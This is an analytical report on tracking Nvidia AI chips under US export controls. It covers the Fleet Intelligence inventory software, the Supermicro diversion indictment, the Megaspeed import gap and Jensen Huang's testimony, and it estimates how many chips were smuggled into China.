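|---|---|
| Serial numbers, GPU model, driver version | The agent reads them from the server |
| Verification result | The chip signs a report on itself and Nvidia checks it |
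| City, country and coordinates | Nvidia's reference page doesn't explain the method |
| "Compute zone", such as a site's name | The customer chooses the label |
| Dates of enrolment and removal | Nvidia's service records them |

The verification result is the strongest evidence of a chip's identity. It comes from attestation, which runs once a day or whenever the customer asks. Nvidia's verification service compares the chip's signed firmware report with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. It also checks that the operator hasn't resubmitted an old report.

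However, Nvidia offers this check only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. For an H100 or H200, the inventory lists a serial number read by software on the customer's server, with no signature from the chip to support it. The hardware could probably support the check, since Intel's attestation service can check an H100, at least when the operator has configured it for confidential computing. The gap matters because H100s and H200s make up much of the hardware that smugglers have reportedly moved to China.

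The evidence of location is weaker. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that the estimate would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, which can be wrong if a customer's traffic passes through another country. The example in Nvidia's documentation gives coordinates to four decimal places, or about 10 metres, but neither response times nor internet addresses can locate a chip that precisely. The report also leaves out the response times, so an auditor can't use them to calculate how far away the chip could be.

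Even a good location estimate may apply only to the server, not the GPU. The landmark test in the previous section works because the GPU signs a new challenge during the timed exchange. If Fleet Intelligence times the agent's messages and verifies the GPU separately, the two results together are reasonable evidence, but not proof, that a particular B200 is in a particular city. Nvidia could fix this by timing the GPU's signed reply.

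Nvidia has improved the software quickly. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes say that version 1.3 fixed a fault that produced duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. Duplicates are a nuisance in a maintenance tool, but an auditor might mistake them for fraud. Version 1.4 added support for older chips such as the A100. A later version of the inventory report can take its data from a server's management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the main system is off. Comparing this data with the main system's could reveal a mistake, though the customer controls both.

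### Who can see the results

Customers view the data on a dashboard hosted by Nvidia. A cloud company's tenants can have their own access and set their own alerts. Customers can also create access keys limited to particular functions, such as viewing reports, and could presumably give one to an auditor.

A simpler option is to send the auditor a signed report. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that anyone can use free software to confirm that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. This would be a clear improvement on the inventory that a data centre types up before an inspection. But a signed report can still be incomplete, because customers can limit it to certain sites, groups of machines or dates. An auditor should therefore ask for an unfiltered report and check it against the sellers' records.

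Sources conflict on how much Nvidia can see. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". But Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see whether its chips turn up in forbidden regions. Nvidia says that the agent streams data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, and that the company gathers anonymous information on faults from all its customers.

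The data therefore do reach computers that Nvidia runs. TechCrunch probably means that Nvidia's staff don't automatically see each customer's inventory, which would be a matter of contract and policy. This could become awkward under US export law, though it is unclear whether BIS's ban on self-blinding covers customer data that a seller stores but chooses not to look at. If the service recorded a B200 in Shenzhen, Nvidia would find it hard to argue that it had no way of knowing.

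### What the tool can account for

TechCrunch also reported that the software can't identify smuggled stock by itself. It covers only the machines that customers enrol. Suppose the operator in Johor enrols 30 of its 40 servers and sells the other ten in their boxes. Its signed report would correctly list 240 genuine GPUs in Johor, but it wouldn't show that there should be 320. Nvidia could close this gap by comparing enrolments with its own sales records and the server makers' build records.

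The software is more useful once a server has been enrolled. If somebody unplugs the server, the service records when it lost contact. An operator can delete a machine from its inventory, or have the service remove machines that have been offline for some time, but reports still list removed machines with the date. A separate log records whether a person or the system removed each one, according to Nvidia's *List node removal history*. An investigator would know roughly when a server disappeared but not where it went, and many servers would have left for innocent reasons such as repair.

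Fleet Intelligence may not keep that history long enough. It stores data for 365 days by default, and customers can change the period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The EAR require exporters to keep their own records for five years. Nvidia could require neoclouds to keep the data for five years too, which would cost little for an inventory.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the company had shipped about 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so the software covers about 1% of them, or less if chips shipped in 2026 are included. If Nvidia's chips are spread around the world in the same way as the industry's computing capacity, about 1.8 million of the 10 million are outside the United States and China. Even if all 100,000 GPUs were in that group, they would make up less than 6% of it. Some are probably in the United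 States, since the American cloud company Lambda was an early user.

The requirement could greatly raise coverage, but there is no good public count of the GPUs that foreign neoclouds own. Coverage also doesn't measure how well the software prevents diversion. An honest operator with 50,000 enrolled GPUs adds more to the total than a suspicious one with 500, but BIS would learn more from the suspicious one.

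Fleet Intelligence doesn't identify the companies behind a cloud operator's tenants either. It records how heavily each GPU is working, which could help an auditor compare a cloud company's bills with its actual use. But the auditor could tell little from that data about which country a tenant is from.

### Who is outside the requirement

The announcement covers only non-US neoclouds. It does not mention large general cloud companies, or the banks, universities, governments and manufacturers that buy chips for their own use. It also does not cover distributors and resellers, even though they hold servers when diversion is easiest.

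Nvidia didn't explain whether "non-US" refers to the company or the data centre, so an American neocloud's site in Malaysia might be exempt. It is also unclear which companies count as neoclouds. A narrow definition would leave out telecoms companies such as Indosat, which reportedly bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a Shanghai start-up to use. BIS would particularly want to know about buyers like that.

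Nvidia also gave no start date and didn't specify how audits would verify locations, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. It is not known whether neoclouds must enrol the servers they already own or only new ones, or who will check that they have enrolled them all. Nvidia would presumably enforce the requirement mainly by cutting off supply to companies that refuse. That should work on neoclouds that want the next generation of chips, but it is harder to apply to one that bought its servers through a reseller, unless Nvidia makes server makers and distributors put the requirement in their own contracts.

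On the day of Nvidia's announcement, Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Fleet Intelligence was not generally available then. Even if it had been, it would have helped only if the customer had first plugged in and enrolled the servers.

### The new compliance posts

Nvidia announced several management changes at the same time. A new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board. The chief security officer, Saša Zdjelar, will now report directly to Huang. A new vice president of global intelligence and national security will also report directly to Huang, with a team that will assess the security risks of products, services and customers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. The board had set up a committee on national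 security and export controls earlier in November, during Huang's brief absence from the company.

When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, it said the compliance officer would report to the board's nominating and governance committee. Within a week the plan had changed, and the officer now also answers to the chief executive, whose sales the officer may need to block. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive".

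In The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*, Adrian Balfour, founder of the advisory firm Envorso, called reporting to both the chief executive and the board "perfectly normal". He considered it more important who can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. Nvidia has not said who holds those powers, and it did not respond when asked why all three executives would report to Huang. In its announcement, Nvidia said the changes would connect compliance with its sales, operations and finance teams.

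This arrangement has some merit, since a compliance officer close to the sales staff is more likely to hear about a doubtful order in time to stop it. But independence is unusually important at Nvidia, because lawmakers are asking what Huang knew about sales to Megaspeed, and he has publicly defended his own dealings with that company. An officer who reviewed those sales would be examining the conduct of someone they report to. Giving the board sole power to dismiss the officer would solve much of this problem while still letting the officer report directly to Huang.

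### Other chip makers

There is much less public evidence about how other chip makers track their hardware. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security reasons. This is plausible because Google keeps most of its TPUs and rents out their computing power.

A company that keeps its chips in its own data centres controls the building, the network and the staff. It can connect to every chip without asking permission and send an employee to check one that doesn't respond. It also knows when it replaces a faulty chip, so it can keep its list of serial numbers up to date. If Nvidia sells 20,000 GPUs to 200 companies, however, it needs all 200 to install its software and keep it running, and some may resell the hardware. Amazon, like Google, has the advantage of direct control,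 in its case over the Trainium chips in its own data centres. Nvidia has the same advantage with its DGX Cloud service, which runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and gave it the experience to build Fleet Intelligence.

A chip maker that keeps its chips and rents them out still needs to check its customers. Google could know exactly where a TPU was and still be unsure who controlled the company renting it. Google has also reportedly begun to supply TPUs for other companies' data centres, where it would face some of the same difficulties as Nvidia.

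AMD sells its accelerators through server makers, much as Nvidia does, which makes them harder to track. Its management software lets an operator read a GPU's serial number, temperature and workload. An operator could use this data to compile an inventory, but AMD would still need a way to confirm where the chips were. Intel also sells AI accelerators, but it is relevant here mainly for its attestation service, which offers customers a check run by someone other than the chip's maker. For Nvidia GPUs, though, Intel relies on Nvidia's own verification service.

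Huawei has little reason to help the US government find its chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because they were probably designed or made with US technology without the necessary licence. A customer abroad might therefore prefer that nobody could prove it had them. Outsiders can only estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei makes, so they have no reliable total for checking any account of where the chips went.

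## The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases involving billions of dollars of hardware show how these checks have worked in practice. US prosecutors allege that insiders at the server maker Supermicro helped divert its machines to China, and one of the three defendants has pleaded guilty. Nobody has publicly accounted for tens of thousands of GPUs imported by Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud. The US government has opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed and put it on the Entity List, but neither step is a finding that it smuggled anything.

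### Early warnings about Supermicro's servers

In April 2024 Reuters reported that ten Chinese universities and research institutes had bought Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. But Reuters couldn't tell whether the Chinese resellers had stocked the servers before the controls tightened in November 2023, according to Focus Taiwan's *Giga-Byte denies sending servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China*.

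By the end of 2024 the Commerce Department had reportedly asked Nvidia to look into smuggling. Nvidia then asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to a summary of The Information's reporting by the Greek news site Liberal. Five unnamed smugglers told The Information that Supermicro's recent checks had not caught them. They may have exaggerated, but from then on Supermicro had public notice that its checks might be inadequate.

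### The Supermicro indictment

Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and a court unsealed it two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are Wally Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member who worked in business development, Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the following account, all of it allegation:

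- 2024 to 2025: a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction. They and Company-1's executives gave Supermicro false records naming Company-1 as the end user.
- Late April to mid-May 2025: at least $510 million of these servers, all assembled in the United States, went to China without a licence.
- August 2025: Supermicro audited Company-1's stock at a rented warehouse.
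- Later: the Commerce Department carried out its own inspection of Company-1's purchases.

Before both inspections, the defendants allegedly set out non-working replicas in place of the missing servers. The Justice Department's account doesn't make clear whether the replicas fooled either inspection team. Even a perfect audit in August would have come about three months too late to stop the $510 million of shipments.

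Company-1's purchases totaled $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say $510 million of that reached China in a few weeks, so the total that reached China over the whole period was presumably higher. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified Company-1 as a Bangkok firm with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort, and reported that US officials suspect Alibaba was one of several end customers. Alibaba has denied ever diverting restricted chips.

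Prosecutors don't describe anyone checking whether Company-1 had enough electricity for its purchases. If an eight-GPU server cost $300,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 of them. If each used 10 kilowatts, plus 30% for cooling and other equipment, the servers would need about 108 megawatts and very large data centres to house them.

The document checks had a different problem because they assume the seller wants to know the truth. They can work when it does. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a separate case in which three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using a supposed end user in Thailand. A company's compliance controls stopped that order and a second one for 500 servers. Those buyers were outsiders, whereas in the Supermicro case one of the company's own directors was allegedly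 working against its compliance staff.

### Supermicro's response and the guilty plea

Supermicro is not a defendant. In March it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, Fox News reported, and Liaw then left the board. In August 2026, after an independent review, the company announced that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who had already left. The Securities and Exchange Commission has sent Supermicro a second subpoena, according to Gerut.

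Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors, and the court set his sentencing for 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew or did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that he still denied the charges. Chang had not appeared in court by then.

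### How Megaspeed became a large Nvidia customer

Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, founded Megaspeed in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company with state investors. According to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The quick approval left very little time to trace the new company's owners.

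| Date | What happened | What it shows about the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia approves Megaspeed | Little time for checks on its owners |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation | Its monitoring had picked up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | The department asks Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records | The government needs the seller's files |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list | Blocked inspections lead to action |
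| November 2025 | More Blackwell chips reach Megaspeed | The no-sell decision doesn't stop all supply |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | The public warning comes 17 months after Nvidia's decision |

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China when Megaspeed bought the chips, the sales needed a licence under the headquarters test. The US government is investigating the company's ownership and possible smuggling (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). C4ADS (2026) used Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership. When the investigation became public in October 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

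### The gap between imports and Nvidia's count

Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to a summary published on MEXC of Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia has reportedly catalogued about 86,000 of them. That leaves about 50,000, or 37%, which would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price.

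More than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of these in Megaspeed's data centres. If both totals are right, Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older chips, so the 86,000 chips Nvidia counted must include at least 18,000 Blackwells, some of which it must have counted in storage or on a later visit. An Nvidia official said in late 2025 that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. According to Crypto News Navigator, the official wouldn't say whether the warehouse stock matched the missing volume.

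A gap like this could have several innocent explanations. Megaspeed may have been storing servers until it had data centres for them. Running 50,000 B200s takes about 114 megawatts, on the assumptions used earlier for the Portuguese order, and new sites often open late. Megaspeed may also have resold some servers lawfully. The customs total could be too high if a server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia appears in both countries' records, and Nvidia may have finished its count before the last imports arrived. Having Chinese customers isn't suspicious in itself, because Megaspeed could lawfully rent computing power to them at the time.

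One explanation is that some of the missing chips went to China. Megaspeed prevented Nvidia from inspecting some of its shipments, which an honest company would have had little reason to do if the boxes contained servers. In 2024 it also presented a rendering of a Shanghai data centre project to investors as its largest site, without naming the country. Loan documents have since listed restricted Nvidia hardware at that project. This evidence makes diversion a serious possibility, but it doesn't account for 50,000 chips, and Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent hardware there.

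Storage also became a less convincing explanation in 2026. By February, a Bain Capital data centre company had given another customer the 68.4 megawatts it had earmarked for Megaspeed, enough to power about 30,000 B200s, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Megaspeed would have had to find another site for the chips or leave them boxed, and an inspector could still count them there.

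Reuters later reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth $13.3 billion, nearly three times the value of the recorded imports. The approvals included deposits, loans and data centre agreements as well as equipment orders, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The $8.7 billion difference therefore doesn't mean that chips worth that much are missing. The largest recorded deals involved Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One was a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, or about $3.5 million each, so they were probably 72-GPU racks. The documents show strong Chinese demand for computing power, but they don't show hardware reaching China or identify the final users.

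### What seven serial numbers could have shown

Nvidia didn't need to count every chip to find out whether more than a third had gone. By the sampling formula from the section on inspections, if 37% were missing, the chance that a random sample of seven would include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.37)^7 = 0.96

That is a 96% chance from only seven serial numbers, provided that Nvidia drew them from the server makers' build records, one per server.

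The sample must also include the sealed boxes. If one of the seven chips was in a box that Megaspeed refused to open, Nvidia should have treated the chip as unaccounted for. Nvidia would then have had a list of particular servers to ask about, rather than a vague impression that the customer was hiding something.

Seven checks would be far too few to clear Megaspeed, though. If 5% of its chips, or 6,800 GPUs, were missing, a sample of seven would have only a 30% chance of including any of them. Even if a check found a chip missing, that would not show that the chip was in China.

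### The no-sell decision

Nvidia spot-checked Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia came to think "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

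If that account is right, the inspections worked in one respect, because Nvidia stopped selling without waiting for proof of smuggling. But Nvidia also had other reasons to act. The Commerce Department had asked for its Megaspeed records a month earlier, and Jensen Huang testified that he had known about the federal investigation since "sometime in 2024". It is hard to tell how much the boxes mattered compared with the investigators' request.

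The decision didn't cut off all of Megaspeed's supply. Another batch of Blackwell chips arrived five months later, in November 2025. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters also show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The suppliers may have bought those chips from Nvidia before June. Even so, a no-sell list has limited effect unless server makers and distributors also follow it, and it is unclear whether Nvidia told them about the decision.

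### Jensen Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang has admitted that people are smuggling Nvidia chips into China, but he has not said that Megaspeed is involved. In a written statement to the Senate, reported in TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*, he said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. He added that recent press reports had raised new questions about Megaspeed and that he wanted a thorough investigation.

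Two days earlier he had told House members that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence to support the smuggling claims, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). That is much weaker than finding that all the chips were there, since Nvidia's staff had not seen inside every box. In her opening statement to the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). If Nvidia catalogued only 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, Huang's claim was false, but he may have been relying on what his staff told him.

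Senators also asked Huang about a November 2025 interview in which he said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier. Huang testified that he learned of that decision only "sometime later" and didn't hear the details of why Teter made it until the week of the hearing, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He had told the House that Tuesday that he didn't know the reason. Teter then testified to the House, and by Thursday Huang could give a reason.

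If his account is true, Nvidia stopped supplying its largest customer in Southeast Asia without its chief executive knowing, and he then went on reassuring the public. That would not reflect well on the company's controls. It is also unclear who is responsible for compliance. Lawmakers reported that he said Teter was in charge of it, but Teter told them that he was not.

Jensen Huang also had an undisclosed sexual relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until early 2026, a period that includes the no-sell decision. He didn't tell Nvidia's board, so the directors had no chance to keep him away from decisions about her company. There is no public evidence that he tried to block the no-sell decision or delay it, and if he really didn't know about it, he couldn't have. But the board had no way to check this at the time.

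### The blacklisting

The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed their investigations in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Six days later BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia, including Apex, to the Entity List. Licence applications to supply them now face a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. It can list a company on that basis without proving that any chip went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex.

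Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips. BIS had left out a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that advanced chips already fall under a separate worldwide rule, so the listing should still stop Megaspeed from getting them. That seems right for the chips at issue here, and McGuire's objection matters more for less powerful chips.

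Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for not listing Megaspeed sooner. Investigators may have waited because an early listing can alert a suspect. But every other seller that screened Megaspeed's name during those months would have found no match.

### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a 96 million yuan loan. The lender's filings listed the rack's serial number and its location, the Shanghai project that Megaspeed had shown to investors. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and a matching model name.

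Gigabyte at first refused to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. Three days later it announced that it had traced the serial number to a rack shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It had supplied the rack as a sample unit, with the necessary permits and a signed agreement against diversion, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it didn't know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

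This is better evidence than an H200 in a Chinese laboratory would be, because Washington has never approved Blackwell sales to China. Jensen Huang once claimed these systems were too big to smuggle, and a full rack can weigh over 1,500 kg. But Bloomberg relied on documents, and a borrower can exaggerate what it owns. Gigabyte's records confirm that the rack exists and went to Malaysia, but someone would have to visit the data centre to confirm that it is there now.

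The trace worked because the serial number survived and the server maker had kept its sales record, but it reached only the first customer. Gigabyte has not named that customer or said whether Megaspeed ever bought from it. The company that pledged the rack says it provides services to Megaspeed, but this doesn't show that Megaspeed handled the rack.

A customs record from May 2025 suggests that officials could have caught such shipments earlier. Another company at the Shanghai project received an $11 million consignment from Malaysia described as storage equipment. Each unit cost $264,108, far too much for storage equipment but about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips. A customs officer could have noticed the mismatch from the paperwork and inspected the shipment.

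### What the sellers knew and whom they told

Aperia, another Singapore company and Nvidia partner, bought 22 Dell servers with H800 chips that reportedly ended up with a Shanghai company founded by Alice Huang. Dell, a fourth seller, stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Singapore's authorities arrested Aperia's chief executive the same month on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

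| Seller and customer | What the seller knew | When it stopped selling | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro and Company-1 | Compliance staff had false records, while a director allegedly knew the truth | No public date | Is cooperating with the US investigation |
| Nvidia and Megaspeed | There was a federal investigation, and Megaspeed had blocked some inspections | June 2025 | Gave US officials inventory details |
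| Dell and Aperia | It had concerns about "unauthorized diversion" | February 2025 | Later confirmed its decision to the press |
| Gigabyte and its Malaysian customer | A serial number linked the customer to Shanghai | Had not announced a stop by 30 November 2026 | Told the press and asked the customer to explain |

Gigabyte's response was the most cautious. It would halt shipments only if it found that the customer had broken their agreement, although it believed it had already sent that customer more hardware in small quantities since the first rack. Under BIS's guidance, a seller should resolve a red flag before shipping again, and a serial number in a Shanghai loan file is a serious one. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed on less evidence.

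None of these sellers had a general duty to warn the others, and a company may fear a lawsuit if it publicly accuses a customer. A confidential report to BIS would carry less risk, and BIS could then alert other suppliers. Knowing about Nvidia's June 2025 decision would have helped Gigabyte, whose unit was one of the suppliers to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

Governments in the region lacked the same information. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia still has no specific law to stop physical re-exports, despite its permit requirement. On the day Gigabyte announced its trace, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them so the authorities could check where the chips were.

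## Estimating how many chips are unaccounted for

Nobody has published a count of the AI chips that have gone missing, and direct evidence covers very few of them. C4ADS searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or half a per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS thinks this total almost certainly understates the flow, since it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

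Researchers have to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for. They can add up the known cases and guess what share of all smuggling those represent, or count the dealers selling smuggled chips in China and multiply by the number each one sells. They can also look for goods that appear in one country's customs records but not in another's.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public attempt, combines the case count with the dealer count. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes rented capacity and missing chips that may be elsewhere, such as in a warehouse in Malaysia.

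### Adding up the allegations

Epoch AI collected 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, ranging from a college student with six A100s to the Supermicro case, which involved $2.5 billion of servers.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten others | 27,000 | 30,000 | 11% |
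| All 12 | 157,000 | 282,000 | 100% |

Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips, reached China. It then reduces the total to allow for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80%.

Using the middle of each range, a rough estimate is 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the other cases, or 191,000 in total. Taking 80% of that gives about 153,000.

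The last step accounts for undiscovered smuggling by dividing the estimate by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled computing power that appears in known cases.

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is right | Total after the reductions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

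Epoch AI does this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a range of estimates. For the case count alone, the median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the 90% interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the right-hand column of the table.

### Where the detection rate comes from

The same 153,000 H100-equivalents can imply a total of 190,000 or 1.5 million, depending only on the detection rate. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval for that rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. This inconsistency mostly affects the low end of the estimated total, because both intervals start at 10%.

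The median estimate draws on research into other crimes, which puts the detection rate at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

A single detection rate is also unlikely to fit every case. A $2.5 billion scheme involves many more people and documents than a dealer with a few servers, so investigators are more likely to find it. Suppose they detect 60% of the computing power moved in schemes as large as the top two and 10% of the rest. The total would then be about 455,000 instead of 610,000, and smaller schemes would account for more than half of it.

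### How much depends on Megaspeed

The two largest cases make up 89% of the alleged total, so the estimate depends heavily on how they turn out. At a detection rate of 25%, the rough calculation gives about 430,000 H100-equivalents if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and about 790,000 if all of them did. The difference is larger than all 12 allegations combined.

Nvidia now disputes that the chips are missing. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company, after visiting more warehouses, said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia hasn't said how many it found in those warehouses. It told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, Megaspeed should add close to nothing to the estimate.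 A list of serial numbers, with the place and date of each check, would be strong evidence for Nvidia's claim.

The company's earlier statements are a reason to want that list. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. Nvidia also told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. In December 2026, Huang conceded that smuggling happens but didn't say how much.

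Even when Nvidia first argued that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, the lack of detailed evidence didn't show that smuggling was rare, because few people were looking for it. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China, and sellers had little legal reason to look for smuggling themselves.

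A newer allegation involves far more chips than the Megaspeed gap. The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. It is also unclear how many of these chips are already in Epoch AI's database.

Even if the report is true and none of these chips are among the known cases, they may not raise the estimated total. The estimate of 610,000 already includes about 460,000 undiscovered H100-equivalents, and these chips could be among them. The total would then stay the same, and the detection rate would rise to about 64%. Adding the chips to the known cases and dividing by 25% again would raise the total to nearly 1.6 million, but that assumes the detection rate is still 25%. The true total could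 be anywhere between these two figures, so a large new case is weaker evidence of a larger total than it first appears.

### Counting the dealers

Epoch AI's other approach starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise for customers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described one order of 2,000.

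For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. A middle guess is 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total. Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the chips. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips for the year.

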